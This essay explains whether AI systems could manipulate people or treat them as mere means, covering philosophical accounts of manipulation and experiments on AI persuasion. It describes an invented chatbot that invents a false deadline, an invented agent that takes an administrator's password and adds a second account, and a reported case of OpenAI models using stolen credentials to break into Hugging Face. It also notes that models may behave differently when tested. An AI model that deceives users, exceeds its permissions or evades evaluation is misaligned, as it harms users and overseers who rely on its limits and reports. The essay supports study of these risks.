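# Could AI persuade people against their interests or treat them as instruments? The case for and against

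## The three worries and how to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Some researchers fear that more advanced systems will manipulate the people they talk to, gather power because it helps with almost any task, and disregard suffering. Others reply that the arguments for these fears have gaps, or that present systems lack the kind of goals the arguments require. Three invented cases illustrate these fears.

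A woman with $20,000 in a savings account asks a chatbot whether she should leave it there. The chatbot recommends a fund with high fees and a poor record. When she hesitates, it falsely claims that the offer closes at midnight and says that waiting would let her children down. She moves the money and loses a third of it within a year.

A company asks an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task) to compile a sales report by Friday. Some of the figures are in a database the agent doesn't have permission to open. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in with it, and creates a second account in case someone changes the password. Nobody asked it to do any of this, but the access helps with the report, as it would with many other tasks. The claim that very different goals lead to the same useful sub-goals is called instrumental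 convergence. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking skill. Nobody had instructed them to, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

A hospital asks a planning system to shorten its waiting list at the lowest cost. The plan puts quick operations first because they shorten the list fastest. People who need a new hip go to the back and spend eight more months in pain. The system's target included only the number of patients waiting and the cost, so the plan didn't take their pain into account.

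In each case a system reaches its target to the detriment of someone whose aims play no part in the outcome. The philosopher Immanuel Kant called this treating a person as a mere means. The saver is the clearest example, because a false deadline works only on someone who does not know it is false, so she could not have agreed to it. The system used the administrator's password for a purpose its owner had not approved. The hip patients fit the description less well, because the plan ignores their pain rather than using it, although it does achieve its savings by taking up their time.

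### How developers make a language model, and turn it into an agent

Most current chatbots and agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have it predict the next word in text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including the sales scripts, fraudulent emails and finance textbooks that its training data very probably contains.

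A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which outputs that earn a reward become more likely in future. The reward comes from two main places:

- people rate the model's answers, and the answers they prefer earn the reward;
- on tasks with a checkable result, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, a correct result earns it.

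Neither reward measures exactly what the developer wants. People can rate an answer highly even if it didn't serve them well, and code can pass its tests through a loophole. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can give a model a tendency that nobody intended. In goal misspecification, the reward doesn't properly capture the real aim. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training data. Either could produce the saver's chatbot. Raters may have preferred confident advice to careful advice. Or many of the training conversations may have rightly called for urgency, such as those with customers who had just lost a bank card, and the model carried the urgency over to a question about savings.

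A company then builds other software around the model, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. To make an agent, developers also connect the model to tools (a web browser, a memory, a program that runs code) and run it in a loop. The model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, until the task is finished or someone stops it. A chatbot without tools can cost the saver money only through what she does after reading its replies, whereas an agent with access to her account could place the order itself.

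### Three sources of harm

The saver could read exactly the same words on her screen for three different reasons.

A person may have directed the system to write messages that persuade people against their interests. For example, a chatbot might sell a worthless fund because the fraudster who set it up told it to. Criminals already use AI-generated text to get people to send money or sensitive information.

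A company's incentives may have shaped the system without anyone ordering it to deceive. For example, a broker earns commission on the fund, and its engineers keep whichever version of the chatbot sells the most. Commercial pressure of this sort already exists. Bengio and colleagues note that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations or put AI sales agents on their websites.

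The system may also have learned the tendency in training, even if no fraudster or commission was involved. If raters favoured replies that left people feeling they had made up their minds, it could have earned good ratings by pressuring people. Bengio and colleagues say only that training on human feedback may reward manipulation.

These sources can overlap. A broker that uses its sales figures as a training signal turns its incentive into a tendency of the model, which may remain when another firm licenses the model for a different purpose. Distinguishing the sources still matters because the remedies differ. A provider can close the fraudster's account, and a regulator can ban the commission. A learned tendency calls for more training or limits on where the model can be used.

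The sources also require different evidence. Testing whether a model manipulates on command shows what a fraudster could do with it, but little about how it behaves with other users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments that make this distinction. In one condition, the model receives a hidden aim and orders to use manipulative techniques. In another, it receives the hidden aim without those orders and is told not to deceive. Comparing the two helps separate manipulation the model was ordered to use from manipulation it chose itself. The comparison cannot show whether a model would adopt such an aim unprompted, because the experimenters supply the aim in both conditions.

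### Capability, propensity, opportunity and severity

Four conditions must hold for any of these scenarios to do serious damage. Bengio and colleagues use the first three to analyse loss of control, their term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, and they consider the fourth, severity, alongside them. The same four conditions also apply to manipulation and neglect.

- **Capability**: whether the system can do the thing at all. For manipulation, this means actually changing what people believe or do.
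- **Propensity**: how often the system does it when nobody has asked.
- **Opportunity**: whether the system has the access and the permissions it would need, and how important the things within its reach are.
- **Severity**: how bad the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it.

Some invented figures show how they combine in the investment case. Suppose that 10,000 savers put the question to the chatbot in a month, that it applies unfair pressure in 2% of those conversations, that the pressure works on one saver in ten, and that each of those loses $5,000. Then:

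10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $100,000 a month, spread over 20 people.

Because the quantities are multiplied together, cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts the total to a tenth, and if any one is zero, the total is zero. However, none of the gaps reduces the total to zero.

If a chatbot lacks the capability to persuade the saver, she ignores the false deadline and keeps her money. The attempt may still have wronged her, which is why Akbulut and colleagues count harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome. A chatbot with no propensity to manipulate won't press her unasked, but this doesn't protect her from the fraudster, who supplies the intention himself. The opportunity might be limited if her bank holds large transfers for two days, or if she rings her brother, who has heard of the fund. Permissions are fairly easy to withhold from an agent, but conversation is much harder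 to restrict because it is what people use a chatbot for. A $100 cap on purchases would reduce the severity to an annoyance for her, though small losses across millions of users could still add up to a large one.

Multiplying the quantities is a simplification because it treats them as independent, which they may not be. Training that rewards sales could make a chatbot both more willing to apply pressure and better at it. Companies are also likely to give more capable agents wider permissions. Propensity is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a low rate of bad behaviour in tests may not hold outside them.

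The other two cases break down along the same lines.

| | The agent that takes access | The planner that ignores pain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It can find a password, use it and keep the access | It can write a plan good enough for the hospital to adopt |
| Propensity | It turns to the password, unasked, when the permitted route fails | It leaves out any harm that the target does not mention |
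| Opportunity | The password is within reach and nobody checks the log-ins | Staff carry out the plan without a doctor's review |
| Severity | Minor for sales figures, grave for a power grid | Months of pain for each patient who waits |

The planner can do harm through indifference, which takes no special skill. A lack of capability is therefore less reassuring in its case than in the saver's, and safety depends more on whether a doctor reads the plan.

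### Who is worried and who is not

The nearest thing to an official view on manipulation is the summary by Bengio and colleagues, who drew on research published before December 2025 and took advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that in experiments AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views. Outside the laboratory, they find documented cases of AI-driven influence but limited systematic evidence that it is widespread or works better than what people write. They think the risk could grow as models improve, as users come to depend on them, and as developers train on user feedback. It could also level off, because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and because in real life people have more to lose from a wrong belief and hear competing views. They also note that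 researchers disagree about where manipulation begins, and that measures against it could make AI systems less useful, for instance as teaching tools.

Experts disagree much more about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others consider it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities. Bengio sounded more alarmed in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. He co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had met "in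 a real system, not a laboratory". The two assessments differ partly because they define loss of control differently. In February, it meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, whereas the panel's definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The break-in ended, so it does not meet the stricter definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

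Governments are also divided. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* describes an open letter in which more than 20 countries insisted that AI must remain under human control. It also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for international cooperation at the UN Security Council. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has warned that deception by AI systems could pose significant global risks. US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejects any global scheme to control AI. He has also called the idea that AI endangers humans a hoax, according to a Bloomberg report that Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي* cites.

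## When persuasion becomes manipulation or works against a person's interests

Most people would say the chatbot manipulated the saver when it invented a deadline and told her that waiting would let her children down. Other ways of getting her to move the money are harder to classify. Whether the move is good for her is a separate question, because fair and unfair methods can both lead to good or bad results.

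Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, fair or unfair. In rational persuasion, the persuader offers reasons and evidence that the other person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the other person's reasoning. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues class it as a form of manipulation. Coercion takes away someone's acceptable choices, such as by threatening to publish her medical records unless she signs.

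A nudge changes the presentation of options without removing any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, gives the example of a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation. Some defenders of nudges say this can't be manipulative, since the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. Noggle answers that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other either, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door.

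### One saver, four methods

Suppose a human adviser wants to move the saver's $20,000 into a risky share fund that pays him a commission. The fund has grown by 7% in an average year, against 2% for her savings account. In its worst year it lost 30%, which would cost her $6,000. He could go about it in four ways:

- He tells her the average return, the worst year, the fees and his commission, and asks her to ring back next week.
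- He tells her the average return and describes the five best years. Everything he says is true, but he leaves out the worst year and the commission.
- He makes forty claims in ten minutes about inflation, tax and share prices. Most are true, but she can't check one before he makes the next, and she signs because he seems to know so much.
- He tells her that the fund closes to new customers at midnight, which is false.

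Few people would object to the full figures or defend the false deadline. Philosophers disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different verdicts on the other two methods.

### What makes an influence manipulative

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view, if there is one, is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, though, this definition excludes the false deadline, because the saver does reason that if the fund closes at midnight, she has to decide tonight. A looser definition would include any influence that isn't rational, but then printing a shocking picture on a cigarette packet or wearing a suit to an interview would be manipulative.

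Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend a more precise version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The selected facts fit this definition because the saver can't see what the adviser left out. The false deadline also fits, because she knows he is hurrying her but not that he is lying.

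The strongest counterexample to the hidden-influence account is a guilt trip that the target recognizes. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there on holiday. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. A defender of the account could reply that she simply acted on a bad reason.

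Klenk has another argument that doesn't depend on the example. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the adviser who invents a deadline hasn't manipulated a saver who sees through it. Whether he is a manipulator would depend on how alert she is. Klenk also worries that governments that accepted the view that manipulation must be hidden might teach the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the people who use them.

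Concealment seems to make manipulation work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. But the interface also explained how the tactics and incentives could harm them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the influence. Their beliefs also still moved somewhat towards the objective, as Klenk would expect if manipulation can work in the open.

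On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, guilt she has no cause to feel, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters. The selected facts count as manipulation if they leave her thinking the fund is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator's own view or the facts set the standard for what is faulty. Suppose the adviser believes the false deadline because his employer told him about it. He has manipulated her only if the facts set the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers nagging as a counterexample to the trickery account. A parent who buys a teenager a phone to stop the nagging believes nothing false, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative.

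The pressure account easily covers nagging. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable choice. An early version, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, describes a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. The account doesn't cover calm misdirection, such as when the adviser presents selected facts without any pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. A post on a Cardiff University blog, *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, adds that the area between persuasion and coercion is vast and not all of it is manipulation, so placing an influence there tells us little about whether it is manipulative.

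Klenk looks instead at how the manipulator chooses a method. Someone acts manipulatively, on his account, when two conditions hold:

- they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- they disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so.

The adviser with the false deadline meets both conditions, because he would use the deadline whether or not the saver learned anything about the fund from it. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggests laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

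The difficulty with this account is its breadth. Parents who turn bedtime into a race care that the child needs sleep but choose the race because it works. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible, since he doesn't use the word as a criticism. He also accepts that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. A harder case is an adviser who gives the saver the full figures only because his records show that this sells more. He would have lied if lies sold better, so he meets both of Klenk's conditions, although she received everything she needed and had a week to think. Part of the answer may be that Klenk defines only acting manipulatively and leaves open what counts as being manipulated.

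The table applies each account to the four methods.

| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full figures | No | No | No | Only if he would have used them whether or not they informed her |
| Selected true facts | Yes, she can't see the gap | Yes, if she now thinks the fund is safe | No | Yes, he picks whatever sells |
| Flood of claims | Unclear: she notices the speed but perhaps not its purpose | Yes, if she mistakes quantity for quality | Perhaps, if it wears her down | Yes, if he doesn't care whether she can follow |
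| False deadline | Yes, she doesn't know it is a lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some philosophers combine two accounts and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but leaves unclear what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle suggests that both lead the target into a mistake. A tricked person gets something wrong, and a person under pressure acts against her better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no exact definition is possible and that influences can only resemble the clear cases of manipulation more or less closely.

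Despite this disagreement, researchers who count how often chatbots invent deadlines will get much the same number whichever definition of manipulation they use. If they count how often chatbots manipulate people with a flood of mostly true claims, the number could depend heavily on the definition.

### Three ways to define a person's interests

None of these accounts settles whether the fund is good for the saver. Three definitions of her interests are common. Her present preferences are what she wants now. Her preferences after informed reflection are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think calmly. Her objective welfare is what makes her life go better whether or not she wants it, such as good health or enough money in old age.

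The definitions often agree, but in some situations they don't.

| The saver's situation | Present preferences | After informed reflection | Objective welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants a quick gain like her neighbour's and has forgotten that she must pay for a new roof next year | Fund | Savings account | Savings account |
| She won't need the money for thirty years and understands inflation, but can't bear to see her savings fall | Savings account | Savings account | Probably the fund |
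| She has thought for months about the risk to her only savings and wants to take it because she enjoys gambling | Fund | Fund | Savings account |

Each definition has a weakness that matters for persuasion. If a person's interests are defined as her present preferences, a persuader can create a preference and then satisfy it. An adviser who spends an hour describing a neighbour's gains from a fund may leave a saver longing to buy it, and by this definition he serves her interests when he sells it to her. Anyone using this definition should at least record what she wants before the conversation starts.

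Informed reflection avoids that problem, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers could give her the full figures and ask her again a month later, though her answer would still be only an estimate of what she would want under ideal conditions. Objective welfare is easier to measure where money or health is at stake, but someone else has to decide what is good for her and may overrule a choice she has thought about carefully.

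On any of these definitions, the outcome can be a poor guide to whether the advice served her interests. A fund that suits her may still lose a third of its value in a bad year, and a reckless one may double. It is fairer to judge the advice by what the adviser knew, or could have found out by asking, when he gave it.

### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Akbulut and colleagues think manipulation always causes process harm, because manipulating a person means failing to respect her ability to decide for herself. They think it causes outcome harm only if it changes her mind and the change is bad for her.

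So manipulation can benefit its target. Suppose the saver's money is already in a failing fund, and her brother gets her out by falsely claiming that withdrawals close at midnight. He saves her thousands of dollars with the same trick the adviser used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious case, in which a man manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may have done the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that something is wrong with the method whatever the result.

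Honest persuasion can also do harm. The adviser who gives the saver the full figures may not ask whether she has any large bills coming. She forgets that she will have to pay for work on her roof, and moves her money. The fund has its worst year, and she has to sell at a loss of $6,000 to pay the roofer. The adviser didn't manipulate her, because he was open with her throughout, but his advice was bad for her, and he could have found that out by asking about her bills.

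Susser and colleagues accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but think the harm to their autonomy is deeper. Others doubt that manipulation always does this harm. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that manipulation is often benign, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If either is right, Akbulut and colleagues go too far in saying that process harm, the harm done by the method itself, is always present. But both views are compatible with the weaker claim that a method can wrong someone even if she ends up better off, in which case counting only losses will miss some wrongs.

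Measuring process harm is also useful in practice because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before they release it, whereas harm to its users mostly comes afterwards.

### Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention. Noggle, for example, has defined it as intentionally influencing someone's attitudes so that they fall short of certain ideals. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's account influencer-centred. If manipulation requires an intention and a chatbot has none, then a chatbot can't manipulate anyone, though the people behind it can.

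One reply is that people manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who show her too little attention. The gifts are a way to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend that. Young children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. These cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan, but Joan and the children still have wishes, and a critic can say that a chatbot has none.

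A different reply is that a system can come to mislead people because misleading them works, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a broker's software tries out closing lines on its customers and keeps whichever sells more. After "There's no hurry", 30 customers in 1,000 buy the fund. After "This offer ends tonight", 50 do, so the software keeps that line, although the offer has no end date. No engineer decided to lie, but the false deadline is in the script because of its effect on people, and the software would have dropped it if it hadn't worked. Similarly, some orchids evolved to look and smell like female wasps because males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen.

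This makes the deadline different from a misprint that happens to rush someone into buying. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, another post on the Cardiff blog, focuses on non-accidental influence, a broader category than intended influence. The broker's script fits that category, as would pressure from a language model that had learned to apply it because doing so was rewarded in training.

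However, selecting a sales line for its effect isn't enough to make it manipulative. The same software would keep a clear explanation of the fees if that sold more, and a clear explanation isn't manipulative. The line must also work by impairing the customer's reasoning. With that condition added, the argument is fairly strong, because the false deadline misleads the customer in the same way whether a salesman invented it or a program selected it.

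Some philosophers still prefer to say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". Klenk's account is based on indifference and needs no plan to deceive, but its first condition does require an aim, and researchers disagree about whether language models have goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another possibility, tracing the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it, which here would put the blame on the broker, who could have read the script.

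In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, and offers new definitions of AI deception and manipulation to support this. One of Tarsney's concerns is that language models could deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale.

### What the European Union's tests would miss

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, such as using subliminal techniques. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Because likely harm is enough, a regulator can act before anyone has lost money.

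The saver who lost a third of her $20,000 to a false deadline has a plausible case under this test. If the same lie had led her to buy a fund that suited her, she would have suffered process harm but probably no significant harm, and the ban wouldn't apply. The test is also hard to apply to small losses. If a chatbot talks a million people into a needless $40 charge, they lose $40 million altogether, but no single customer loses much. Whether the ban applies could then depend on whether a regulator may add the losses together.

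The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead focuses on the model itself, before a broker or anyone else builds a product on it. The code is for developers of models that can do many kinds of task, and it names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. But the code is voluntary, and it is poorly suited to a broker who takes an ordinary model and writes a false deadline into its instructions for a few hundred customers. That case affects few people, and the fault lies in the broker's instructions rather than in the model.

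Akbulut and colleagues say that the Code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Both tests are therefore hard to apply to experimental evidence, because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. Their experiments measure smaller changes in belief and behaviour instead, and a regulator would have to judge what those changes imply for someone whose savings are at stake.

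## How well AI persuades in experiments, and why

Researchers have measured how far chatbots can change people's minds mostly on political questions, and nearly always with a model that they had told to persuade. The results are therefore evidence of how well chatbots can persuade, but not much evidence of how likely they are to try without being told to.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, a participant reads a statement such as "The UK should build more nuclear power stations" and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. They then talk with an AI model that is randomly assigned either to argue for the statement or, as a control, to chat about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards, the participant rates the statement again.

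Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between their final ratings must come from the conversation or from chance. Researchers need the control group because ratings can change even when nobody argues for anything, for example because people have had longer to think.

Suppose five people have the persuasive conversation and their average agreement rises from 45 to 56. The control group also starts at 45 and ends at 46. The effect is 56 − 46 = 10 percentage points (pp). Very different individual changes can produce the same average, as these invented ratings show.

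| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 10 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| After, if everyone moves equally | 21 | 41 | 56 | 71 | 91 | 56 |
| After, if only A moves | 65 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 56 |
| After, if nobody crosses the midpoint | 40 | 48 | 49 | 63 | 80 | 56 |

If everyone moves equally, C goes from mild disagreement to mild agreement. In the last row, nobody changes sides. A 10 pp effect therefore doesn't mean 10% of people changed their minds. When the outcome is a donation from a £1 bonus, 10 pp means people gave 10p more on average.

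Individual ratings vary a lot, so researchers need thousands of participants to measure an effect of this size precisely. They usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, there may be no effect.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest set of such experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 percentage points.

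In the UK experiments, talking to a model changed people's minds more than reading what it had written. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had an effect of 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 3.6 points larger. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of controversial political issues in the United States, in which neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The UK experiments probably deserve more weight on this question because their sample was far larger, and a smaller study can easily miss a difference of three or four points.

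Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what makes one model more persuasive than another. They compared models of different sizes, trained some further, changed their instructions, and gave some of them information about the person they were talking to.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.59 pp |
| A hundred times more (a projection beyond the largest models) | 3.19 pp |
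| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.50 pp |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.32 pp |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Information about the user | 0.43 pp |

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed, as far as the researchers could tell, only in their post-training. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

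The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this had no clear effect on persuasion. The other used a reward model, a model they trained to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This helped the open models much more than the commercial ones, possibly because a commercial model's drafts are more alike and leave less to choose from.

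The researchers compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on political campaigning did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their experiences and listening to the answers.

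Personalisation made surprisingly little difference, given the widespread public concern about messages tailored to individual voters. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than 1 percentage point, although even half a point could matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

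How post-training and prompting compare with scale depends on how large an increase in scale one considers. A hundredfold increase in computing power would add more than the instruction to use facts, but it would cost an enormous amount, while anyone can change an instruction in a minute. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 to 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Limits that large companies put on their own models would not stop someone from doing this.

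Combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personalisation would have an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Experiments on elections in three countries

A study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same month, covered candidates as well as policies. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one candidate in a national election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The researchers concluded that such dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025).

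Nature Asia (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning of that kind evidently doesn't remove the effect, though it may reduce it. As in the UK experiments, facts and evidence worked better than the alternative, which here was talking about a candidate's personality. Nature Asia also reports that in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. The models were explicitly told to stay truthful, so a campaign that wanted only accurate arguments could still have spread false ones.

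People don't always vote the way they say they will, and in an experiment no rival campaign responds to what the AI says.

### AI against human experts

None of this shows whether a skilled person would do better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a model that did not discuss politics. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use facts and evidence.

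The weakest human group was a sample of ordinary online workers. To find more persuasive ones, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The last group, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

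| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment. On that basis, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 pp rather than 4.6 pp.

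In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

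The researchers found little sign that any individual persuader was better than the average for AI. They made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice, and none exceeded that average. The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. The researchers had adjusted extreme scores towards the group's average, because each person had too few conversations to measure their skill precisely. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly higher than AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

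AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position. It was 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. It was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its replies were made about as short and slow as theirs. In Study 1, a debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while the AI's was 294 words long and took less than a second. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

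### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Crime fell by 5% last year" counts as such a claim, but "people deserve to feel safe" doesn't.

1. AI produces text far faster than a person can type it.
2. The extra text has room for more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 in a conversation, and the slowed version about 12.
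3. Persuaders who make more claims change people's opinions more, whether they are human or AI.
4. AI therefore wins mainly because it makes more claims, and most of its advantage should disappear in a comparison with humans who make equally many.

The third step rests on a comparison of 13 conditions, such as debaters before coaching or a particular AI model. For each condition, the researchers plotted the average number of claims against the average effect on opinion. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions (R² = 0.89). They used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40, so an extra claim adds less when there are already many.

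The R² of 0.89 describes averages over hundreds of conversations, so it doesn't show that counting the claims a particular person heard would predict whether they will change their mind. In the 2025 experiments, which had many more conditions, the corresponding figure was 44%, or 75% for commercial models alone.

For the fourth step, the researchers estimated the effect of having an AI partner after accounting for the number of claims. The remaining effect was small, and its interval included zero. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI had to slow down, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

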